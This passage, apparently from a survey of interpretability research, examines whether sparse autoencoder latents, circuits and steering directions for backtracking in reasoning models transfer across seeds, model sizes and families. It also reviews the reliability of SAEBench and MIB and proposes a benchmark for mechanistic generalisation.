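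where $n$ is the number of tokens in a sentence and $A_h(i, i-1)$ is the attention from token $i$ to the one before it. Heads that specialise in this appeared after roughly 2 billion tokens in every model. The growth curves correlated at 0.99 on average between seeds of the same size and at 0.95 between sizes. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and more strongly. But the heads' locations varied. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Trott measured only where the heads attend, not whether the model's predictions depend on them.

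No one has run a comparable test on backtracking, because retraining a reasoning model costs far more than retraining a small Pythia. The distilled models in Venhoff's study were all trained on R1's outputs, so they are not independent runs.

Researchers can more easily retrain the dictionary, and the results depend heavily on the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries on identical activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched latents one to one between two dictionaries, maximising the average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

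Dictionaries trained with different seeds shared only 30% of their latents for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents each, and 42% for Pythia-160M, with about 32,000 each. Across nine Pythia seeds, about 35% of a dictionary's latents appeared in no other. Overlap increased with longer training but decreased with dictionary size. TopK dictionaries reconstruct activations better than those trained with an L1 penalty, but they were less consistent across seeds.

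Some latents without a partner were still interpretable. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. A single dictionary therefore misses interpretable features that another run would find. Paulo and Belrose also learned from Google DeepMind that every Gemma Scope dictionary started from the same seed, which may make latents look more similar from one layer to the next than they are.

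*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) offers a less discouraging interpretation. The latents that recur across seeds carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The others have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface patterns, but together they can cover the same subspace in every run. For example, if a concept occupies four dimensions, two dictionaries can each cover it exactly with four perpendicular latents, even if no latent in one has a similarity above 0.5 with any in the other. Comparing those dictionaries latent by latent would show no matches.

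Small dictionaries may avoid the problem. Venhoff and colleagues retrained a 15-latent dictionary for ORZ-7B with five seeds and matched 93.3% of latents at the same 0.7 threshold. However, they note that the directions within their dictionaries tended to be nearly parallel. If that was true of the ORZ-7B dictionary, latents for different behaviours could also pass the threshold. The comparison needs a baseline for latents that should not match.

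Galichin's reasoning latents came from one dictionary. Researchers should check that such a latent, or at least its subspace, appears in a second dictionary trained with a different seed before concluding that it reflects the model.

### Another size

Tigges and colleagues provide the best early evidence that a circuit can persist across model sizes. They traced circuits for four tasks through 300 billion tokens of training in models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For the Mary and John task, they measured how much of the performance depended on each step of the algorithm found in Pythia-160M. The scores were also generally above 50% in the larger models, and above 70% for the final step. However, the 160M model lacked a type of head for detecting repeated names that the others used, and larger models tended to have larger circuits.

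Tigges and colleagues studied models from one family, all trained on the same data, using tasks simple enough for small models. They warn that harder tasks allow more algorithms, so their result is weak evidence about whether models with 1.5 billion and 671 billion parameters backtrack in the same way.

*VERS* (2026) tests transfer between sizes in reasoning models directly. It starts with a steering direction in Qwen3 1.7B that makes responses shorter and less full of doubt. To move the direction to a larger model, it runs both models on the same tokens and fits a linear map from the small model's activations to the large one's. With $W_U$ as the map's matrix and $N$ as the original direction, the new direction is

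$$N_t = \frac{W_U N}{\|W_U N\|_2}$$

The mapped direction reduced both the number of tokens and the number of paragraphs expressing doubt at every model size tested, up to a mixture-of-experts model with 235 billion parameters. A map between activations a few thousand numbers wide has about ten million weights, so fitting it takes little compute beyond running the two models. The steering strength needed tuning for each model.

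A direction that changes behaviour seems to transfer between models more easily than a full account of what an activation contains. *VERS* used linear maps to apply a natural language autoencoder trained on the 1.7B model to the 8B and 30B models. The autoencoder's reconstructions explained 33% to 39% of the variance in the larger models' activations, compared with 63% for the 1.7B model, and its descriptions contained little that was specific to the larger models.

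### Another model family

Evidence is scarcest across model families. *VERS* covers only Qwen3, Ward's direction comes from one Llama model, and the ORZ models all share a Qwen2.5 base. Bogdan's team studied both a Qwen and a Llama model, but both were trained on R1's traces.

*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits for modular arithmetic were 52% to 82% similar in structure across GPT-2, Pythia and Llama. That range is hard to interpret functionally, because circuits can evidently share much of their structure without being interchangeable. In the study of task variants, pairs of circuits that failed to transfer in either direction still had a median overlap of 0.45 in their most important connections, compared with 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both.

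Models from different families have no matching heads or layers. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) therefore learns an alignment that predicts a target model's circuit from a source model's, and trains it so that the predicted circuit reproduces the target's behaviour. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) uses linear maps to transfer abilities between models of different sizes and families. It measures success by accuracy on reasoning benchmarks. Most earlier work on transferring steering directions dealt with safety or style instead, and often judged success by crude signs such as refusal phrases.

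The missing experiment on backtracking is fairly simple. Researchers could derive Ward's direction separately in reasoning models from several families, including some trained by reinforcement learning, and map each direction into the other models. They would then count how often the steered model abandons a wrong answer and reaches the right one, because counting "wait" would mainly show that the models share a word.

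## SAEBench, MIB and a benchmark for mechanistic generalisation

Researchers need a common test to compare how well directions, circuits and dictionaries carry over between models. The two main shared benchmarks are SAEBench, for sparse autoencoders, and the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), for a wider range of methods. Both cover several models but apply each method to every model separately, so neither measures whether an explanation found in one model holds in another. Hu and colleagues wanted a benchmark that would measure this.

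### What SAEBench measures

Most work on sparse autoencoders compares designs by how well they reconstruct activations with a given number of active latents. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested whether designs that do well on this measure are also more useful. They trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs on one layer each of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. Each autoencoder had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, with roughly 20 to 1,000 active at a time, and was trained on 500 million tokens. They then scored the autoencoders on eight metrics.

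| Metric | Test |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Replace activations with reconstructions and measure how much the model's predictions suffer |
| Automated interpretability | Have a language model describe a latent, then use the description to predict which passages activate it |
| Sparse probing | Train a classifier for a known concept on one, two or five latents |
| RAVEL | Change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, and check that related facts stay the same |
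| Feature absorption | Look for unexplained gaps in a latent, such as one for words starting with S that ignores some of them |
| Unlearning | Suppress latents for dangerous biology and check that other knowledge survives |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Remove latents for gender, for example, and check that a biased classifier of professions becomes less biased |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Remove latents for one class and check that only that class's classifier gets worse |

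Feature absorption is a side effect of sparsity. Every pig is a mammal, so a dictionary with separate latents for "pig" and "mammal" needs both to be active to represent a pig. If it instead learns "pig" and "mammal except pigs", it needs only one. The reconstruction is just as good, but anyone who uses the second latent to detect mammals will miss pigs.

The BatchTopK design reconstructed activations best with fewer than 100 active latents, where Matryoshka dictionaries ranked fifth of seven. A Matryoshka dictionary contains smaller dictionaries nested inside it, each trained to reconstruct activations by itself, so it learns broad concepts as well as narrow ones. Despite their weaker reconstruction, Matryoshka dictionaries did best on five of the eight metrics at ordinary levels of sparsity. The old ReLU design reconstructed worst, but its largest dictionaries did best at sparse probing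 with a single latent, provided more than 200 latents were active.

Increasing SAE size from 4,000 to 65,000 latents also had mixed effects. It generally improved loss recovered and automated interpretability, but most designs got worse on absorption and SCR. Karvonen and colleagues concluded that better reconstruction at a given sparsity does not reliably improve practical performance.

Even the ranking of designs differed somewhat between the two models. Matryoshka's advantage on SCR in Gemma 2 2B disappeared in Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suggest this is because Pythia-160M represents the tested concepts too weakly.

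The full SAEBench suite takes about 110 minutes per dictionary on one consumer GPU, after two and a half hours of setup. The paper's text gives 65 minutes, which matches its table only if RAVEL is excluded.

### Noise in the SAEBench scores

Chanin (2026), who had helped to build SAEBench, audited its metrics in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and found that two of them should not be used to evaluate dictionaries.

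The simplest check was to score the same Gemma Scope dictionary five times with different random seeds. Two single scores must differ by about 3.9 standard deviations of those results for the difference to be meaningful. For automated interpretability, this threshold was 0.016, small enough for most comparisons. For TPP with 50 latents removed, it was 0.083, nearly as large as the average score of 0.094.

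Chanin also scored dictionaries at several points during training. With 500 latents removed, both SCR and TPP scores fell as training progressed, which would imply that an untrained dictionary is better than a trained one.

A third check used artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions, so the correct dictionary was known in advance. Chanin trained 35 dictionaries on them and added a perfect one for comparison. At its standard setting, SCR ranked the perfect dictionary below 11 of the trained ones. TPP had almost no correlation with how closely a dictionary matched the true directions. Sparse probing did much better, with correlations of up to 0.87. But in its easiest version, which uses 16 latents, nearly every dictionary scored above 99%, so the test could not distinguish good dictionaries from excellent ones.

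Small improvements are especially hard to detect. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design with three seeds each. On many of the scores, including SCR and TPP at several settings, a different variant scored best with each seed. Only seven of the 34 scores separated the variants with confidence, and four of those measured reconstruction. A team that tries several designs and publishes the best result from one run could easily mistake chance for an improvement.

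The audit weakens part of the case for Matryoshka dictionaries, since SCR and TPP were two of the five metrics they led. They also led the other three, RAVEL, sparse probing and absorption, although Chanin did not audit absorption. The most reliable metric in the audit was a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five.

### How MIB scores a circuit

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods that need not use a dictionary. The benchmark has two tracks, one for finding circuits and one for finding where a model stores a particular intermediate result. Its core tasks are the Mary and John sentences, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions from the ARC dataset. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For the circuit track, the team also trained a small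 model to contain a known circuit.

Every prompt comes with a fixed counterfactual, such as the same sentence with different names. To test a circuit $C$, the benchmark's code replaces everything outside it with activations from the counterfactual run. It then measures $m$, the gap between the model's scores for the original answer and for the counterfactual answer. The circuit's faithfulness is

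$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component replaced. Suppose the gap is 4 in the full model, −4 with everything replaced and 3 with only the circuit intact. The faithfulness is then 7/8, or about 0.88.

Larger circuits usually score higher, so Mueller and colleagues test each method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and plot faithfulness against size. The circuit performance ratio is the area under this curve. The circuit-model distance is the area between the curve and perfect faithfulness, so 0 is best.

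Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients performed best overall. Exact activation patching needs a separate run for every connection, which was too slow for the larger models. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects of all connections at once, and the integrated version averages the gradients over five steps between the counterfactual and the original prompt. Its distance scores, where lower is better, ranged from 0.00 to 0.22, compared with 0.68 to 0.75 for random circuits. Its worst score was for the harder ARC questions on Llama.

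These scores are less informative about small circuits than they seem. The horizontal axis is the share of all connections, so circuits with less than 1% of the connections, the only ones a person could hope to read, account for 1% of the area. A method whose circuits recovered nothing until they included the whole model would score 0.75, about the same as random circuits.

The methods also rank differently when they are tested against the known circuit. On the model that contains it, the overall winner scored 0.71 at separating true from false connections, where 1 is perfect and random circuits scored 0.44. A simpler version of attribution patching, which replaces activations with averages, scored 0.78, although it did far worse on faithfulness in GPT-2 (0.29 compared with 0.03, where lower is better). Evidently, the method that best finds connections that reproduce a behaviour is not always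 the best at finding the connections the model was built with.

### Latents against neurons

In MIB's causal-variable track, researchers hypothesise about the steps a model takes. For example, when it adds 17 and 25, it might store a "carry the one" variable. They choose the part of an activation they think holds this variable and copy it from a run on 30 + 47, where nothing is carried, into the run on 17 + 25. If they are right, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of these swaps that produce the predicted answer.

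Mueller and colleagues compared several ways of dividing an activation into parts. Distributed alignment search learns new directions for the variable from examples of what each swap should produce. The other methods start with fixed units and learn only which to swap. These units can be sparse autoencoder latents from public dictionaries such as Gemma Scope, or neurons (the individual numbers in the activation). The table gives some of the scores, averaged across layers.

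| Variable | Model | Alignment search | Neurons | SAE latents | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the answer, easy ARC | Gemma 2 2B | 76 | 63 | 54 | 43 |
| Position of the answer, easy ARC | Llama 3.1 8B | 74 | 69 | 55 | 47 |
| Carry the one | Gemma 2 2B | 31 | 33 | 32 | 29 |
| Carry the one | Llama 3.1 8B | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |
| Country of a city | Gemma 2 2B | 57 | 53 | 49 | 49 |

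Neurons beat latents by 1 to 14 points in all 16 comparisons the paper reports, but at the best single layer latents were a point ahead in a few cases. Alignment search usually did best, as expected, because it learns its directions for the variable being scored. No method did well on the carry variable in Gemma, which may not use such a variable.

This is evidence against the idea that a dictionary's latents are the natural units of a model's computation. But, as with Google DeepMind's probes for harmful intent, the researchers already knew what they were looking for. MIB does not test whether a dictionary can reveal a variable that nobody had proposed.

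*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a public workshop competition built on the benchmark's two tracks, with a leaderboard that stays open to new entries. One entry, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), explored ensembles of several circuit-finding methods.

### High scores on untrained models

A metric for explanations should give a low score when there is nothing to explain. Heap and colleagues tested this by training sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing. In several settings, these autoencoders scored about as well on automated interpretability as those trained on real language models. Lamsiyah and colleagues, who review the experiment, conclude that such metrics may fail to distinguish what a model has learned from structure that exists without training.

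Some of that structure probably comes from the text. An untrained model still converts every occurrence of a word into the same initial vector. A dictionary can therefore learn a latent that activates on "Paris", and the description "activates on the word Paris" will predict the latent's activity very well, even though the model encodes no facts about Paris.

The scoring can also make results look better than they are. In SAEBench's version, the judge sees 14 passages per latent, ten of them chosen at random. If none of those ten activates the latent, a judge that always answers "inactive" is right 71% of the time. For comparison, the Gemma Scope dictionary in Chanin's audit scored 84%.

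Korznikov and colleagues ran a different control, using a real language model but a dictionary with random features. According to Chanin, they found that random features matched trained dictionaries on automated interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. Two of the researchers, Galichin and Dontsov, had earlier led the search for reasoning latents in the distilled R1 model.

The two controls catch different mistakes. If an untrained model scores as well as a trained one, the metric mostly reflects the text or the architecture. If random features score as well as learned ones, training the dictionary added nothing that the metric can detect. A score is hard to interpret without both controls, though neither result would show that trained dictionaries are meaningless.

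### Models with a known answer

Artificial activations and planted circuits let researchers check an explanation against the truth, but they are far simpler than a language model trained on real text. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) tried to get closer by training a five-layer model on short children's stories. They let only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer activate at a time, which forces neurons to specialise. On a version of the automated interpretability test where guessing gives 0.5, these neurons scored 0.87, compared with 0.61 for an ordinary model that predicts text equally well. In 14 of 15 further examples, a circuit of 50 neurons or fewer reproduced at least 95% of the model's confidence in its prediction.

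Each MLP layer's output is exactly the sum of eight known directions, so the team could check whether a dictionary recovers them. A transcoder's directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with the true ones, compared with 0.47 for a sparse autoencoder.

The setup of the comparison favours the transcoder, however. The team gave it the same number of units as the layer it was imitating, with the same number active, so the two designs were almost identical. In an ordinary model, where the MLP isn't sparse, the transcoder's advantage could be smaller. Neither method recovered the directions closely, even with the right settings.

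### Five dimensions of a good explanation

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) complain that researchers often choose favourable examples, leave out baselines and reward explanations that are easy to understand over ones that are true. They propose judging every method on five dimensions.

| Dimension | What it covers | Example of a test |
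|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether importance scores match real effects | Compare each component's score with the effect of changing it |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour the explanation covers | Count the prompts on which the components matter |
| Stability | Whether the finding survives irrelevant changes | Repeat with other random seeds or paraphrased prompts |
| Causal validity | Whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific | Remove them, isolate them, and test unrelated behaviour |
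| Human interpretability | Whether people can understand and use the explanation | Give it to people who have to debug a model |

The framework's tests would have revealed several of the problems in earlier cases. A stability test would have shown that many latents disappear when a dictionary is retrained, and a specificity test would have shown that suppressing a model's most active latents can damage everything it does. Barez and colleagues also warn against expecting perfect scores, because circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explain 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour.

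None of the example metrics in the framework's summary involves a second model. Stability is the closest, but it covers only changes in seeds, training checkpoints, settings and wording. An explanation could therefore score well on all five dimensions and be true of only one model.

### No reasoning models, and very short texts

SAEBench's dictionaries are for Pythia and Gemma 2 models, and several of its tests cut every text to 128 tokens. MIB uses short prompts that the model answers immediately. Chanin's audit uses unordered artificial activations instead of text. The Sparse Transformer takes at most 256 tokens. None of these includes a reasoning model or a long chain of thought.

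A trace of 32,768 tokens is 256 times as long as SAEBench's 128-token texts. Dictionaries reconstruct activations less well later in a text, and attribution graphs for longer texts take much more compute and are harder to interpret, so success on these benchmarks is weak evidence that a method will work on reasoning traces. It is also unclear how to extend MIB to reasoning traces, because its scores depend on matching counterfactual prompts and the traces are hard to align.

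### What a generalisation benchmark would need

Backtracking is a good starting example because it occurs in many models and researchers already have a candidate mechanism for it. The benchmark needs a behavioural measure of backtracking that doesn't depend on words like "wait". One way is to take a correct trace, change a number in one of its calculations, let the model continue from there and record how often it still reaches the right answer. A direction that helps models recover from these planted mistakes would be changing more than their style.

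Researchers should then state the mechanism as a prediction before they see any results on the new models. For example, they might predict that adding a certain direction about a third of the way through the model will raise the recovery rate by at least 10 percentage points without making the model abandon correct work. They should also name any models in which they expect the direction to fail. Otherwise, a team could try every layer and strength in the new model and report whichever worked.

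The test models should differ from the original in known ways. Ideally they would include another training run of the same model, a model of another size, one from another family, and both distilled models and ones trained by reinforcement learning. Models distilled from R1 should count as one group, since they may have learned the same habits from it. Trace length should also vary. For example, a team might find its direction on traces of up to 4,000 tokens and have to predict its effect at 32,000.

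Three comparisons would show what the explanation adds. Steering with random directions of the same strength would show how much any disturbance helps, which matters because random noise alone made the distilled Llama model write "wait" more often. Running the method on a model with random weights would show whether the metric gives high scores to empty explanations. The third comparison is with a linear probe trained on the new model's activations to predict whether it will recover from the mistake. If the probe predicts recovery better than the supposed mechanism does, the explanation may still be correct about the cause, but it isn't the best tool for monitoring.

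Part of the benchmark should have a known answer. The organisers could train pairs of small models that behave identically, where some pairs share a planted circuit and others have different ones. A good method would report a match only for the pairs that share a circuit. This guards against a problem with activation patching that Makelov and colleagues found and Lamsiyah and colleagues describe. A patch can change a model's answer through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, so an intervention could work in two models without revealing how either works. The organisers should also submit a perfect explanation of the planted circuits. If it doesn't get the top score, the scoring is wrong, as it was for SCR.

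Finally, the benchmark needs a compute budget, or the best-funded team could win by searching longest. By the earlier estimates, a limit of 100 H100-hours would cover two dictionaries of 65,536 latents for a 27-billion-parameter model, but not one dictionary of 16 million. The budget should include the compute used to transfer the explanation, because a transfer that takes more compute than starting again on the new model saves nothing. The test itself takes little compute. Running 200 traces of 32,768 tokens under three conditions means processing about 20 million tokens, which would take some 3 GPU-hours at the speed Goodfire reported for Kimi, though generating text would be slower.

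### A worked score

A simple score compares three versions of the same intervention on the new model. One uses the direction transferred from the original model, one uses a direction fitted on the new model, and one uses a random direction:

$$\text{transfer score} = \frac{E_{\text{transferred}} - E_{\text{random}}}{E_{\text{refitted}} - E_{\text{random}}}$$

Here $E$ is the effect of each, such as the share of planted mistakes from which the model recovers. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the transferred direction has an effect of 0.20, the refitted one 0.50 and the random one 0.05. The score is

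$$\frac{0.20 - 0.05}{0.50 - 0.05} = 0.33$$

Once the effect of random steering is subtracted, the transferred direction has a third of the refitted direction's effect. Dividing the raw effects, 0.20 by 0.50, would give 0.40, but this would count some of the effect of any disturbance as the mechanism's own.

With 200 traces per condition, the 95% confidence interval for this score runs from about 0.19 to 0.47. Four times as many traces would halve its width. Many differences between methods would be smaller than that, so the benchmark would have to publish intervals with the scores.

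The score is also unreliable when refitting barely works. If the refitted direction had an effect of only 0.07 and the transferred one 0.10, the score would be 2.5, but only because the denominator is close to zero. Barez and colleagues warn of the same flaw in a widely used measure of patching. The benchmark should publish all three effects and give no score unless refitting clearly beats random steering.

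### Overfitting to the benchmark

Once researchers compete on a benchmark, their methods may improve on its tasks without improving elsewhere. MIB's organisers chose two of its four tasks because interpretability researchers had hardly studied them, and they keep a private test set, which for the Mary and John task contains names and objects that never appear in the public data. A test of generalisation needs new models as well as private prompts. There are few families of open reasoning models, and competitors could study all of them in advance. The organisers could train small reasoning models and keep them private, and add large ones as companies release them.

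Repeated submissions can inflate the top score even if nobody cheats. If 20 methods all had a true score of 0.33, each measured with the uncertainty in the example above, the highest measured score would average about 0.46 by luck alone. Limiting the number of entries and retesting the leaders on fresh traces would remove most of this advantage.

### Whether one score can suit every explanation

Karvonen and colleagues chose not to combine SAEBench's metrics into a single number, because any weighting would be arbitrary and would hide trade-offs between the metrics. This objection is stronger for a benchmark that compares circuits, dictionaries and written descriptions of activations. Lamsiyah and colleagues argue that even claims about a single latent need different evidence depending on whether they concern its meaning, usefulness for prediction, causal role or value for controlling the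 model. The transfer score above only measures whether an intervention has the same effect in another model. It can't be applied to a description that suggests no intervention, and it doesn't show that two models use the same algorithm.

Averaging transfer scores across models could also penalise a correct explanation. In another invented example, a team predicts that its steering direction will work in models trained by reinforcement learning but not in distilled ones, and the scores are 0.60 and 0.02 respectively. The average of 0.31 looks mediocre, although both predictions were right. A benchmark should report each model's score separately and give credit for correctly predicting where a mechanism stops working. A leaderboard could still rank entries that make the same kind of claim, such as steering directions for backtracking, without ranking them against circuits or dictionaries.
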